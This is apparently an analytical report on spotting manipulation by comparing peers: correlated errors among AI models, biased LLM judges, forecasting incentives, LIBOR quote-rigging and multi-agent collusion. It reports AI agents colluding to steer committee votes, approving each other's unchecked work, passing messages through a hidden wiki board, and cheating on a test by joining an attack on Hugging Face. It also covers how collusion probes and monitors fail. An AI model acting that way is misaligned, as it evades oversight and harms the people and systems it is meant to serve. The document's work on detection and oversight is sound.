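When the tester subtracts the consensus from a member's answer, the truth and the shared error both cancel, so the gap contains only individual errors. If every member is 30 points too high for the same reason, all the gaps stay small and no rule that uses only gaps can flag anyone. Shared error also makes the panel look more precise than it is. If the correlation between members' errors is 0.5, their answers are spread only about 71% as widely as the size of those errors would suggest.

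An honest member without the shared error has the opposite problem. Suppose eight of nine members have errors with a correlation of 0.5, while the ninth is just as accurate overall but makes its mistakes independently. The tester flags any member more than three standard deviations from the average of its peers. If the errors are normally distributed and the tester knows the spread well, this rule would flag one of the eight about 0.5% of the time when compared with similar peers, but it would flag the independent member 9% of the time. At a correlation of 0.8, the independent member's rate rises to 32%. The rule mostly detects that this member differs from the rest, even though it is no less honest or accurate.

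The numerical estimates show a shared bias that could make a correct answer the outlier on real questions. All 15 models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, with the switch at around two million for the median model. Their errors grew by 0.21 to 0.48 orders of magnitude for each tenfold change in the true value. For a quantity of two trillion, those trends imply answers between about 18 and 760 times too low, so a model that gave the correct figure would be far outside the group. The tester can't simply correct for the trend, because it explained a median of only 17% of the variation in the models' average errors from question to question.

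Using one AI model to grade others causes a similar problem. When Kim and colleagues used a model's own answers as the answer key, models got credit for sharing its mistakes and none for answering correctly where it had failed. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade written answers from 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Accuracy could explain much of this, since accurate models earn higher marks and also resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on the multiple-choice version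 of the questions Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 51%.

Checking for disagreement between models gives no warning when they all make the same mistake. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) altered true statements by changing a number or a name and asked three small models whether each statement was true. They counted how often all three accepted a false statement, excluding alterations that the stronger GPT-4o also missed.

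| What was altered | All three judges fooled | Expected if errors were independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 15.9% | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| A name | 3.1% | 0.2% | 18 |

A ratio alone is a poor guide to the danger, because the smaller problem has the larger ratio. In a further test with altered attributes, the ratio was 55, but it was based on a single statement that all three got wrong.

Many evaluation systems check an output more closely only when judges disagree. When Zhou and Lin tried this, 20% of the statements with false numbers passed because the judges had accepted them unanimously. Larger models did not fix the problem. On 190 false scientific claims, a panel of three larger judges was unanimously wrong 21 times, compared with 10 times for the small judges.

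### A correlation of 0.77 between forecasters

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares forecasts by three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three are effectively a single forecaster with some noise.

The trouble is in the definition of an error. Spiro subtracts the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, from each forecast:

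error = forecast − outcome

Forecasters' errors move together whatever they think, because the outcome is the same for all of them. If one forecaster always answers 10% and another always answers 60%, their errors are −90 and −40 points when an event happens, and +10 and +60 when it doesn't. The correlation between their errors is exactly 1, although neither has read the questions.

Good forecasters have the same problem. Suppose that half of all events happen, and that each of two forecasters has a private source that is right 70% of the time. Each forecasts 70% when their source indicates that an event will happen and 30% when it indicates that it won't. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and their sources err independently. Their forecast errors still correlate at 0.84, which is higher than the correlation for the three AI models.

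For calibrated forecasters who are independent once the outcome is given, the expected correlation is

correlation = √(*B*₁*B*₂) / *V*

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are their Brier scores and *V* is the variance of the outcomes, which cannot exceed 0.25. The three models had Brier scores of 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182, so the formula gives an average of about 0.7 or more. Most of the 0.77 could therefore arise without any shared mistakes.

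Subtracting 0.7 from 0.77 would not give the true correlation, because the three models were poorly calibrated and all overestimated how often events would happen. Spiro repeated the analysis without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training, and found a correlation of 0.78. The formula gives more than 0.9 on the remaining questions, which shows how rough it is for poorly calibrated forecasters. The 0.77 gives some indication of how little averaging the three forecasts would improve their Brier score, but it doesn't measure how far the models share misconceptions.

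Spiro compares the figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters in earlier work. That comparison means little unless the studies defined error the same way and used equally unpredictable questions. Kim and colleagues' third test has a similar weakness. They asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, subtracted a human rating from each model's rating to get its error, and found correlations of about 0.65 between models' errors. Any quirk in the human rating enters every model's error, which can raise the correlation.

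A better measure would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not. Within each group the outcome is constant, so it can't create a correlation. For the two forecasters with private sources, the result would be zero, as it should be. Fortuna and Bertalanič make a comparable correction for numerical estimates by removing the trend between the errors and the true value. This lowered the correlation between two models' average errors from 0.83 to between 0.60 and 0.69, so much of the shared error remained.

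Even within one group, forecasters who read the same accurate news will change their forecasts together, which reflects shared knowledge rather than a shared mistake. A second step is therefore to subtract a strong reference forecast made at the same time, instead of the outcome, and correlate the differences. The Metaculus community's forecast would be a natural choice for Spiro's data, since its Brier score was only 0.084. Its own errors would again enter both differences, but they are much smaller than the jump between 0 and 1. Finally, the tester should calculate the same measure for pairs of human forecasters on the same questions, to learn how large an ordinary correlation is.

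### Is a dissenter likely to be right?

People who disagree with their peers over a long series of decisions are usually less accurate. *How to Detect High-Performing Individuals and Groups* (Kurvers et al., 2019) found that people whose yes-or-no decisions resembled other people's tended to be more accurate in medical diagnoses, geopolitical forecasts and general-knowledge answers.

The earlier formula for how often two independent raters agree shows why. When the peers are right 75% of the time, a member with 90% accuracy agrees with them on 70% of questions, and a member with 60% accuracy agrees on 55%. But if misleading questions reduce the peers' accuracy to 40%, the better member agrees on 42% and the worse one on 48%. The better member agrees less often whenever the peers' accuracy is below chance. Shared errors can have the same effect even when the peers are mostly right, because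 agreement then partly measures whether a member makes the same mistakes as its peers.

The strength of a majority on a single question depends heavily on how independent its members are. Suppose nine members each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and eight of them disagree with the ninth. If all nine are independent, the odds that the eight are right are (0.7/0.3)⁷, or about 376 to 1. If the eight are repeating one source, which is also right 70% of the time, they count as only one vote and the odds are even. A tester who counts votes without knowing how correlated they are can't tell which of these odds is closer to the truth.

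*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to recognise some questions on which the minority is right. One example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. In this method, each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

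Suppose 65% of people say yes and expect 75% to agree with them. The other 35% say no but expect 70% to say yes, because they know Philadelphia is a tempting answer. The average prediction is about 73% yes, but the actual share is only 65%, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the method picks it. This works because people who know the right answer can often foresee the common mistake, while people who make the mistake are less likely to expect others to give the right answer.

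Choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one given more often than the models predicted, could help when an honest AI model disagrees with its peers, if the models can predict each other's answers. It is less suited to catching manipulators, who could also lie about their predictions. A model that gives a false answer and predicts that hardly any others will agree makes that answer look more surprisingly popular.

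A dissenter can also be useful without being the most accurate member. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer forecasters on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. It measured how far apart two models' forecasts were, which avoids the problem with the shared outcome. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts. Grok 4 and an open model that the team had trained for forecasting differed more from the others.

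They then tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the five models, with no more than three from any one. The best combination took two forecasts from the specially trained model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi. Grok ranked only third in accuracy by itself, but excluding it lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the other could take its place. The differences are small, the questions were few, and the team chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on. The ranking is therefore only suggestive, but it shows that a tester who removed the most unusual models could make a panel less accurate.

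The mathematical reason is an identity for the squared error of an average forecast:

(average forecast − outcome)² = average of (forecast − outcome)² − average of (forecast − average forecast)²

The last term measures how much the members differ, and it always reduces the panel's error. In the invented panel of nine, the forecast of 40% accounts for 84% of this term. But the same forecast also enters the first term, and if it is a bad one, it can raise that term by more than it raises the last. An unusual answer therefore improves the average only if it is accurate enough for the benefit to exceed the harm. The identity holds equally for honest and manipulated answers.

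### When rewards push honest forecasters apart

Forecasters sometimes deviate from the consensus because they want to win. Suppose that ten people forecast one event, the most accurate one wins a prize, and ties are broken at random. Everyone knows that the true probability is 30%. If nine of them say so, the tenth has a 10% chance of winning by honestly saying 30% too. Answering 29% raises that chance to 70%, because it wins whenever the event doesn't happen, and answering 31% raises it to 30%, because it wins whenever the event does happen.

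Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament with 30 ordinary players and one who knew the exact probabilities of every result. Players forecast five numerical quantities, and the top three players won prizes. When the perfect forecaster was honest, it finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time, not much better than luck. Distorting its forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%.

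The most successful distortion left the central estimates unchanged and altered only the forecaster's stated uncertainty, so a tester who compared central estimates would not have noticed it. With more questions, luck matters less and distortion brings less advantage. In the simulations, the incentive to distort the answer to a single question was much weaker after about ten questions. A panel that draws its members from short tournaments is therefore more likely to contain honest experts with exaggerated answers. Flagging such an answer isn't entirely mistaken, because it does differ from the forecaster's best judgement, but the forecaster was trying to win a prize, not to move the consensus.

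A badly designed score can also push everyone in the same direction. Sempere and Lawsen found one on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. It averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open, but a question that ended early carried the same weight as if it had stayed open longer.

Take an event with a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now. If it doesn't happen then, the question stays open for the rest of the year and resolves as "no", and the forecaster can switch to 0% after the second week. A forecast of *p* for the first two weeks has the expected score

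0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²

The lowest, and therefore best, score comes at *p* = 74%. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast that is far too high worsens the score only slightly, because the forecast stood for only two of 52 weeks. If most of a panel learned to exploit the rule, the consensus would be near 74%, and the member who honestly forecast 10% would be the outlier. Sempere and Lawsen saw a broadly similar pattern in a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the early forecasts looked too high. They doubt that anyone did this on purpose. Forecasters may have learned to do it from their scores.

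### When rewards push honest forecasters together

Other rewards encourage forecasters to copy each other, or *herd*. Some sites score a forecaster relative to the average score of everyone on the same question. The identity for squared errors shows that the average forecast can never score worse than the average forecaster, so even someone who knows nothing about the subject can safely copy it. Metaculus at the time rewarded people for forecasting many questions, and Sempere and Lawsen judged that a newcomer could reach its top 100 within a few months by entering the community's median on every question. Copies make a panel look large and united while adding no information. They also delay the effect of news on the consensus, because people who copy a forecast often don't return to update it.

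Penalising divergence would make herding worse. Suppose that a forecaster loses points for inaccuracy and also for distance from the consensus:

penalty = (forecast − outcome)² + *λ* × (forecast − consensus)²

Here *λ* sets how heavily distance counts. If the forecaster's honest estimate is *x* and the expected consensus is *c*, the best forecast to submit is

(*x* + *λc*) / (1 + *λ*)

With *λ* = 1, the panel member whose honest estimate is 40% would answer 26%, halfway to the consensus of 12%. A tester would lose half of this member's disagreement with the consensus, and if the member was right, the panel would lose its only warning.

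Even if the penalty leads the member to move closer to the others, it might still be flagged. If all nine members move halfway towards 12%, the median absolute deviation also halves, from 2 points to 1. The modified z-score of the member now at 26% is 0.6745 × 14/1, or 9.4, the same as before. Members who want to avoid flags would have to move closer still, which would shrink the spread again, and the panel could end up agreeing almost perfectly without any member having learned anything.

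AI models that see each other's answers can converge even when disagreement isn't penalized. Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of models debate their estimates for three rounds. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the part of the error common to all of a model's answers to a question barely changed. Models that revised their answers alone gained at least as much accuracy. An outlier rule applied after such a debate would find very few outliers, whether or not the consensus was right. Testers should therefore collect every answer before the models see each other's, and base rewards on outcomes or trusted items instead of closeness to the panel.

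## What have experiments and incidents with AI agents shown?

Testers can't keep every answer secret until the end if the models are supposed to work together. An AI *agent* is a language model that can act, such as by running code or sending messages. Many applications now have several agents discuss a problem, check each other's work or vote. Researchers have planted faulty and hostile agents in such groups to see whether the other agents, or an outside monitor, could cope with them. In mid-2026, two incidents involved large numbers of agents that no researcher had planted and that cooperated against the rules.

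### When most of the group is hostile

A classical result in computer science is that a network can reach reliable agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are Byzantine (arbitrarily faulty or malicious). *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups of seven language-model agents often kept the right answer even when six were "malicious".

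The six malicious agents in this experiment ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, and had the same helpful instructions as the one honest agent, GPT-4o mini, so they were not trying to mislead anyone. On ten school-level maths problems, 63 to 71% of the group's first answers were right, depending on the test. Even if the honest agent never made a mistake, the other six must have been right 57 to 67% of the time. The correct answer therefore often had a majority before discussion began.

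AI agents answered ten questions about safety, and only 23 to 34% of their first answers were right. They then read their neighbours' answers and revised their own. The group's final answer was right on between one and nine of the ten questions, depending on which agents could communicate with each other.

Zheng and colleagues' own method was given a harder test, in which only one of the seven agents was right at the start, and the group still chose the correct answer to all ten questions on both tasks. The method uses a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's *activations* (the numbers its network computes as it writes) and scores how likely the model's answer is to be correct. Each agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour with a higher score. The group then picks the answer with the highest average score, so an answer held by one agent with a score of 0.9 beats an answer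 held by six agents with scores of 0.6. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

The group kept the right answer because it used the probe's scores instead of counting votes, so the agents didn't need to judge the content of each other's answers. When every agent could communicate with every other, all seven ended up with the right answer. Only three did in a chain, and only two in a star with a malicious agent at the centre, as one would expect if the honest agent convinced only its direct neighbours.

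This result is compatible with the earlier limit on what answers alone can reveal when colluders are half the panel or more, because the probe was trained on questions with known answers and so added outside information. It judged 84 to 95% of test answers correctly. When Zheng and colleagues instead asked the agents how confident they were, the group was right on only two to four of the ten safety questions.

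Hostile agents can also exploit this version by claiming to be certain, as in the earlier tests by Lee and colleagues, and stronger models did not help. Lee and colleagues also tested four honest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside three hostile agents on competition maths problems. All four honest copies solved every problem at first. After the agents exchanged answers under the confidence method, a majority of the honest copies were right on only 10% of the problems, compared with 93% when each agent scored the others' answers itself.

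Judging content therefore protected strong agents from a confident minority, but this depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them. Honest agents were also a majority in all their experiments, so neither study shows what happens when most of a group deliberately misleads the rest.

### Why a faulty agent looks like a hostile one

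Lee and colleagues class faulty agents (honest but weak) with hostile ones, and their experiments show why. The hostile agents sent answers from a weaker model, so they made the same kind of mistakes as an honest weak agent and differed only in the confidence they claimed.

One test used four strong agents and three others, of which one, two or all three were hostile and the rest weak. If hostile agents did more damage than weak ones, accuracy should have dropped as the number of hostile agents rose. With all agents connected, the majority of the honest agents solved 26 of 30 problems with one hostile agent, 25 with two and 28 with three.

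Discarding poor answers, whatever their cause, helps a group reach the right one. It is less useful for detecting manipulation, because an agent that its peers consistently reject may be sabotaging the group or may simply be the weakest model in it.

How an agent reacts to correction could be a clue to its intent. On a set of 500 maths problems, the weak honest agents went from solving about 43% to solving between 55 and 60% after several rounds of reading better answers. An agent sabotaging the group has no reason to improve. But an overconfident weak agent might not improve either, and Lee and colleagues did not test this as a way to recognise intent.

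### Agents with instructions to collude

Some detectors look inside the models for signs of collusion, and they have appeared nearly perfect in published tests. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) shows that much of this success came from the design of the tests. Every colluding agent had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a detector could score well by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent obeyed it.

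Mohsin and Rahman built committees of three, four, five, six or eight agents, all copies of the same fairly small model, Qwen3-14B. Each committee discussed a case in areas such as hiring or research funding for four rounds, then voted between two options, one of which the evidence supported. In 1,000 of the committees, one or more members received a private instruction to steer the group towards the other option (the *target*) without being noticed. If there were several such members, they could also exchange private messages. In 412 committees, all of them voted for the target.

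The most useful comparison is with agents that refused. In 300 further committees, some members received the same instruction and private invitation, plus a note saying they had decided not to go along. They refused in 681 of their 706 private replies. In another 600 committees, members had a private instruction and a private channel but an honest reason to coordinate.

One of the detectors Mohsin and Rahman tested applies peer comparison to a model's internal activations. It flags an agent if its activations differ too much from the average for 100 normal messages. They rebuilt this detector, AcMAS, from its published description because the original code is not public.

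| Agents | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Received the collusion instruction and refused | 85% |
| Coordinated privately for an honest reason | 76% |
| Ordinary committee members | 19% |

A flag is 4.6 times as likely for a colluder as for an ordinary member, so it helps distinguish the two. But it is only 1.04 times as likely for a colluder as for an agent that refused an instruction to collude, so it provides almost no evidence of whether an agent that received the instruction obeyed it.

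A second published detector, a probe from a benchmark called NARCBench, also failed to separate colluders from refusers. Its AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier with no access to the model separated colluders from ordinary members with an AUC of 0.88, using only the length and number of an agent's messages, its place in the speaking order and the size of the committee. Against refusers, its AUC was 0.54. A detector can therefore score well against ordinary members without detecting anything about collusion.

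### Can a probe detect the decision?

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe, using refusers and honest coordinators as examples of agents it should not flag. It detected 86% of collusion attempts before the vote, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It separated individual colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00.

Most of this success still came from the instructions. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the text that the model processed, leaving the agents' own public messages unchanged, the AUC fell to 0.61. The probe also flagged 59% of the committees in which the supposed colluders had made no private deal and had not voted for the target. (Removing the text gives the probe unfamiliar input, which may account for part of the drop.)

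To look for the decision to collude itself, researchers instructed agents to collude but told them they could choose whether to go along. 1,802 agents joined in and 560 refused. A probe trained to separate a clearer set of joiners from the refusers could not rely on the instruction, because both groups had received it. It distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUC of 0.73 even after the instruction was gone. But its best version caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and more training examples did not improve it. Its worst false alarms were honest coordinators, who also agree with each other in private.

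A probe that mainly recognises instructions can still be useful if the tester cannot see them, for example when an attacker has planted one in a document that the agent reads. The tester would learn of an attempt to manipulate the agent, and would then have to find out whether it had succeeded.

To test collusion without a collusive instruction, Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal directly into some agents' networks and gave every agent honest instructions. Their instruction-based probe ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.995). But the old threshold, meant to produce 1% false alarms, flagged 21% of committees whose members had received comparable honest training and 28% of those with unmodified members. The probe's ranking is therefore of little practical use until the tester resets the threshold on honest agents of the same kind. The decision probe had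 no false alarms in this test but found only 14% of the colluding committees.

### Flagging a group instead of an individual

A tester usually doesn't know how many members are colluding. Flagging only the highest score misses accomplices, and comparing each agent with all the others allows colluders to mask one another. Mohsin and Rahman adapted a *scan statistic*, which tries every possible group of suspects and calculates

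*S* = (suspects' average score − others' average score) / √(1/number of suspects + 1/number of others)

Suppose a probe gives five agents scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 2.9 and 3.1. *S* is 2.1 when only the highest-scoring agent is a suspect, 3.2 when the top two are, and 2.2 when the top three are. The method therefore flags the top two.

In the experiment, the scan identified exactly the right agents without being given their number. These were also the agents that had the instruction, so the result mostly shows that the scan can pick out a high-scoring group.

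Unlike a comparison of answers, the scan works without an honest majority, because the probe's training data fixed which scores point towards collusion. The detection rate stayed between 70 and 91% for groups of two to seven colluders, including groups that outnumbered the honest members. However, the tester must be able to read every agent's activations, which outsiders normally can't do with commercial models.

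### What the public discussion reveals

Without that access, a tester can compare only what agents say and how they vote, and the votes make detection look much easier than it is. A rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the target had an AUC of 0.99, because the study counted collusion as successful only if all the colluders voted for the target. That rule can't be used before the vote. AI judges that read the conversation had an AUC of 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it.

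Mohsin and Rahman wanted to know how well any comparison of public positions could detect the attempts before the vote. They had a separate model label which option each message supported, and its labels matched the majority of three human readers for 97% of 60 sampled messages. They then gave a classifier every member's position in every round, how the positions changed and how many members backed the target. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 5% of the attempts.

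In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target before the vote, and the classifier caught none of these attempts. It caught only about one in eight of the remaining 43%. Honest members can also support the target, and the study deliberately included committees in which someone openly preferred it or the chair mentioned its lower cost.

The silent attempts rarely worked. They made up only 19% of the successful attempts. This means that about 14% of silent attempts succeeded, with every colluder voting for the target, compared with about 78% of the others. Missing them would therefore affect fewer decisions than the 57% suggests, but the tester would not learn which agents had been willing to collude.

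The ceiling also depends on the task. In a second experiment, committees reviewed code that contained a hidden flaw, and the colluders tried to get the code approved. Just over half of the attempts were silent, much as in the first experiment, but the same kind of classifier caught 36% of all attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. One person wrote the scenarios for both experiments, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for other settings.

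### Agents that approve each other's work

Agents can also start to favour each other without being instructed to. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, two agents repeatedly checked each other's work and decided whether to accept it. The rules allowed an agent to accept work only if it had seen the complete record of that work, but the record was too long to send. According to *PROVE* (2026), which builds on that experiment, agents accepted work without the record at least once in 93.6% of series across ten models, but never in the first episode.

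In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) repeated the game with three newer models to find out what keeps the behaviour going. The agents checked computer code. Their full records ran to between 2,000 and 24,000 characters, but they could exchange only two rounds of 200 characters. They earned points for judging correctly whether the other's work was right, so accepting it usually earned points. Cahyono saved 15 pairs per model once both agents had accepted each other's work twice, then resumed each pair under different conditions.

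| Share of episodes with mutual approval | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Collusion can therefore continue after the incentive for it is gone. A tester who finds that two agents now gain nothing by favouring each other cannot conclude that they are judging independently, because they may still be favouring each other as they did before.

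Comparing the two agents with each other would reveal nothing either, because both accept each other's work. A fresh agent is a much better peer for comparison. When Cahyono erased one agent's memory after the reward had stopped, that agent accepted none of its partner's unverified work, while the partner kept accepting in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. This difference appears only because the fresh agent has no history with its partner, and it may not last. When the reward continued, the fresh agent always rejected work at first, but mutual approval returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, all the DeepSeek runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs.

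It is debatable whether all of this counts as collusion. Some pairs explicitly agreed to ignore the rule, but GPT-6-Luna's pairs never did, and the agents in them relaxed it privately. The agents also still rejected most bad work when they could check it. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty code, agents with a history of mutual approval accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, and agents with erased memories never did. The agents had learned to skip a check they could not perform, and most resumed it as soon as they could.

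Mohsin and Rahman tried their instruction-based probe, the most sophisticated detector in the committee experiment, on published episodes from Shi and colleagues' experiment, and it did no better than chance. A simple classifier that counted words reached an AUC of 0.89, because these agents openly discussed what they were doing.

### A message board on a German wiki

In September 2026, the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that AI agents had been using DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a private message board. Fortune (2026) attributes the posts to OpenAI's agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that thousands of agents had traded answers to a timed test there and volunteers kept finding similar sites.

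Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, used the wiki's published edit records to test statistically for coordination, counting how many pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours came from two different agents. If agents were responding to each other, there should be more such pairs than after randomly shuffling the agents' names among the edits.

In the first result, all 2,286,667 pairs of edits came from different agents, with a *p*-value of 0.0005. This was guaranteed, because the program had excluded every pair by the same agent before the test began.

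Shuffling the names doesn't correct this. Suppose agent A edits a page twice and agent B edits it once. Of the three possible pairs of edits, two are by different agents. If the tester keeps only those two, the score with the real names is 100%. Shuffling can assign both edits in a pair to A, which lowers the score to 50%, and no shuffle can raise it above 100%. The real data will therefore look more coordinated than the shuffled data, whatever the agents did. The *p*-value of 1/2,001 was also the lowest that 2,000 shuffles can give.

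Murtuza noticed the mistake because the two counts were identical. The corrected test formed the pairs without using the names and excluded a few general pages, such as the front page, that almost everyone edits. Of the 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.6%) were by different agents. Random shuffling among 606 agents produced an even higher share, so the edits were clustered within agents, which tended to make several changes in a row to the same page.

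This doesn't show that the agents were working alone. Murtuza also searched the text of the edits and found relay messages in 4,320 of 13,692 revisions, or 31.6%. An earlier search for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33, because the agents used terms like "relay" and "cohort". All 132 flagged revisions in a hand-checked sample contained at least one of the more distinctive terms, but such a check can't show how many messages the search missed.

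The timing test counted pairs of edits, not whether agents used each other's messages. An agent that reads a message and uses the answer without editing the page leaves no pair to count, while one that edits its own page ten times leaves 45. Murtuza also notes that a test like this has little power to detect moderate coordination among so many agents. Depending on a single step in the program, a tester who relied on edit times alone could have reported overwhelming evidence of coordination or no evidence, even though the messages were available to read.

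### The attack on Hugging Face

The second incident began with a test of hacking ability at OpenAI in July 2026. According to the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

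An outlier rule based on the majority would have flagged the agents that stayed out, because taking part was normal among the agents on the message board. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious, and it would have been among the first flagged. This is an inference, as METR did not test such a rule on these agents.

The totals of 700 and 1,200 are a poor basis for estimating how many agents abstained, because some of the other 500 were not active during the attack. METR gives a better figure for 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly. A majority rule applied to this group would have passed the 480 or more agents that quickly joined the attack and flagged the rest, at most about 53.

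A wider panel might well have exposed the attackers. The 700 were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, so a rule that compared their network activity with everyone else's could have flagged them. But the comparison would have been flawed, because the agents ran on several models and many had solvable tasks. An honest agent with an impossible task might also behave unusually. A fairer comparison would be with agents that ran on the same model, had equally impossible tasks, and had never had access to the message board.

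## What did comparing banks' submissions reveal about LIBOR manipulation?

Outsiders compared banks' published LIBOR figures for four years before regulators released any of the banks' internal messages. Researchers could then check those comparisons against the messages. After the Hugging Face attack, METR could read what the agents had written to each other within weeks.

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from each other without collateral. *Essays on Libor Manipulation* (Youle, 2014) reports that more than $300 trillion worth of contracts referred to it by 2007. Each working day, every bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow just before 11 am. The dollar panel had 16 banks until early 2011, and its LIBOR was the average of the middle eight quotes. The administrator then published that average along with each bank's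 quote.

Publishing the quotes gave banks a reason to quote too low, since a high quote suggested that lenders considered the bank risky. Banks also held contracts whose value depended on the final rate. In September 2008, Deutsche Bank calculated that a change of one basis point (0.01 percentage points) in LIBOR or its euro equivalent, Euribor, could earn or cost it €68 million, according to *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012). A bank that wants to look sound always lowers its own quote, whereas a trader who wants to profit from the final rate may want it higher or lower.

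### How a discarded quote moves the rate

Suppose eight banks honestly quote 3.00%, 3.01% and so on up to 3.07%, and the calculation drops the two highest and two lowest quotes. The bank that quoted 3.07% wants a lower rate.

| Its quote | Quotes that count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.07 (honest) | 3.02, 3.03, 3.04, 3.05 | 3.035 |
| 3.02 | 3.02, 3.02, 3.03, 3.04 | 3.0275 |
| 3.01 | 3.01, 3.02, 3.03, 3.04 | 3.025 |
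| 3.00 | 3.01, 3.02, 3.03, 3.04 | 3.025 |

The bank's false quote of 3.00 lowers the rate by one basis point, even though the calculation discards that quote. It moves an honest 3.01 into the average and an honest 3.05 out of it. An outlier rule would not single out the false quote, because another bank has honestly quoted 3.00. The false quote's modified z-score is only 0.8, while the honest quote of 3.06 now has a score of 1.2.

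Eisl and colleagues point out that a single bank can still move a trimmed rate, contrary to a common misconception. Using real quotes from 2005 to 2012, they calculated that one bank could have moved the Australian dollar rate by 1.13 basis points on average, the US dollar rate by 0.45 and Euribor by 0.17. At the end of the period, these rates had seven, 18 and 43 banks respectively. Three banks acting together could have moved each rate slightly more than three times as far. Using the median would have reduced the effect by about a third, though in the eight-bank example the median also falls by one basis point.

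### When the whole panel quotes low

If all the banks understate their borrowing rates by the same amount, comparing their submissions with each other won't reveal it, so a tester needs a comparison from outside the panel. One candidate was the price of a *credit default swap*, a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. The riskier a bank seems, the more this protection costs, and in a frictionless market the bank's borrowing rate should be close to the risk-free rate plus the price of the swap.

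On May 29, 2008, the Wall Street Journal reported that several banks' LIBOR quotes were significantly lower than their swap prices implied. The newspaper acknowledged that its analysis did not prove anyone was lying. The financial crisis had disrupted the swap market too, so the gap could have come from inaccurate swap prices rather than inaccurate quotes.

Youle also describes a comparison of LIBOR with the rate that dealers bid for dollar deposits held outside the United States. Before August 2007, banks' LIBOR quotes were 6 to 12 basis points above that rate, as expected, because offered rates are normally higher than bid rates. LIBOR then fell below the bid rate, by 10 to 40 basis points until late summer 2011, and did not rise above it again until early 2012. This is consistent with widespread understatement, but the crisis had also disrupted many other normal relationships between interest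 rates.

Documents that regulators later published show that comparison with peers had itself encouraged low quotes. On September 3, 2007, Barclays quoted 6 to 9 basis points above the next-highest bank for dollar loans of three different lengths, and a Bloomberg columnist asked what the market knew about Barclays. Senior managers then told the bank's submitters to stay closer to the others. On November 29, the submitters believed that 5.50% was right for one loan length, which would have put Barclays 20 basis points above the other banks. They instead quoted 5.30%, the same as another bank. If their estimate of the bank's borrowing costs was correct, the honest quote would have been an outlier, and they misreported those costs by moving towards the consensus.

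### Screening for too little variation

A *variance screen* flags prices or quotes that vary less than honest competition would lead one to expect. It can look at a rate that barely moves over time, or at quotes that barely differ between banks on one day:

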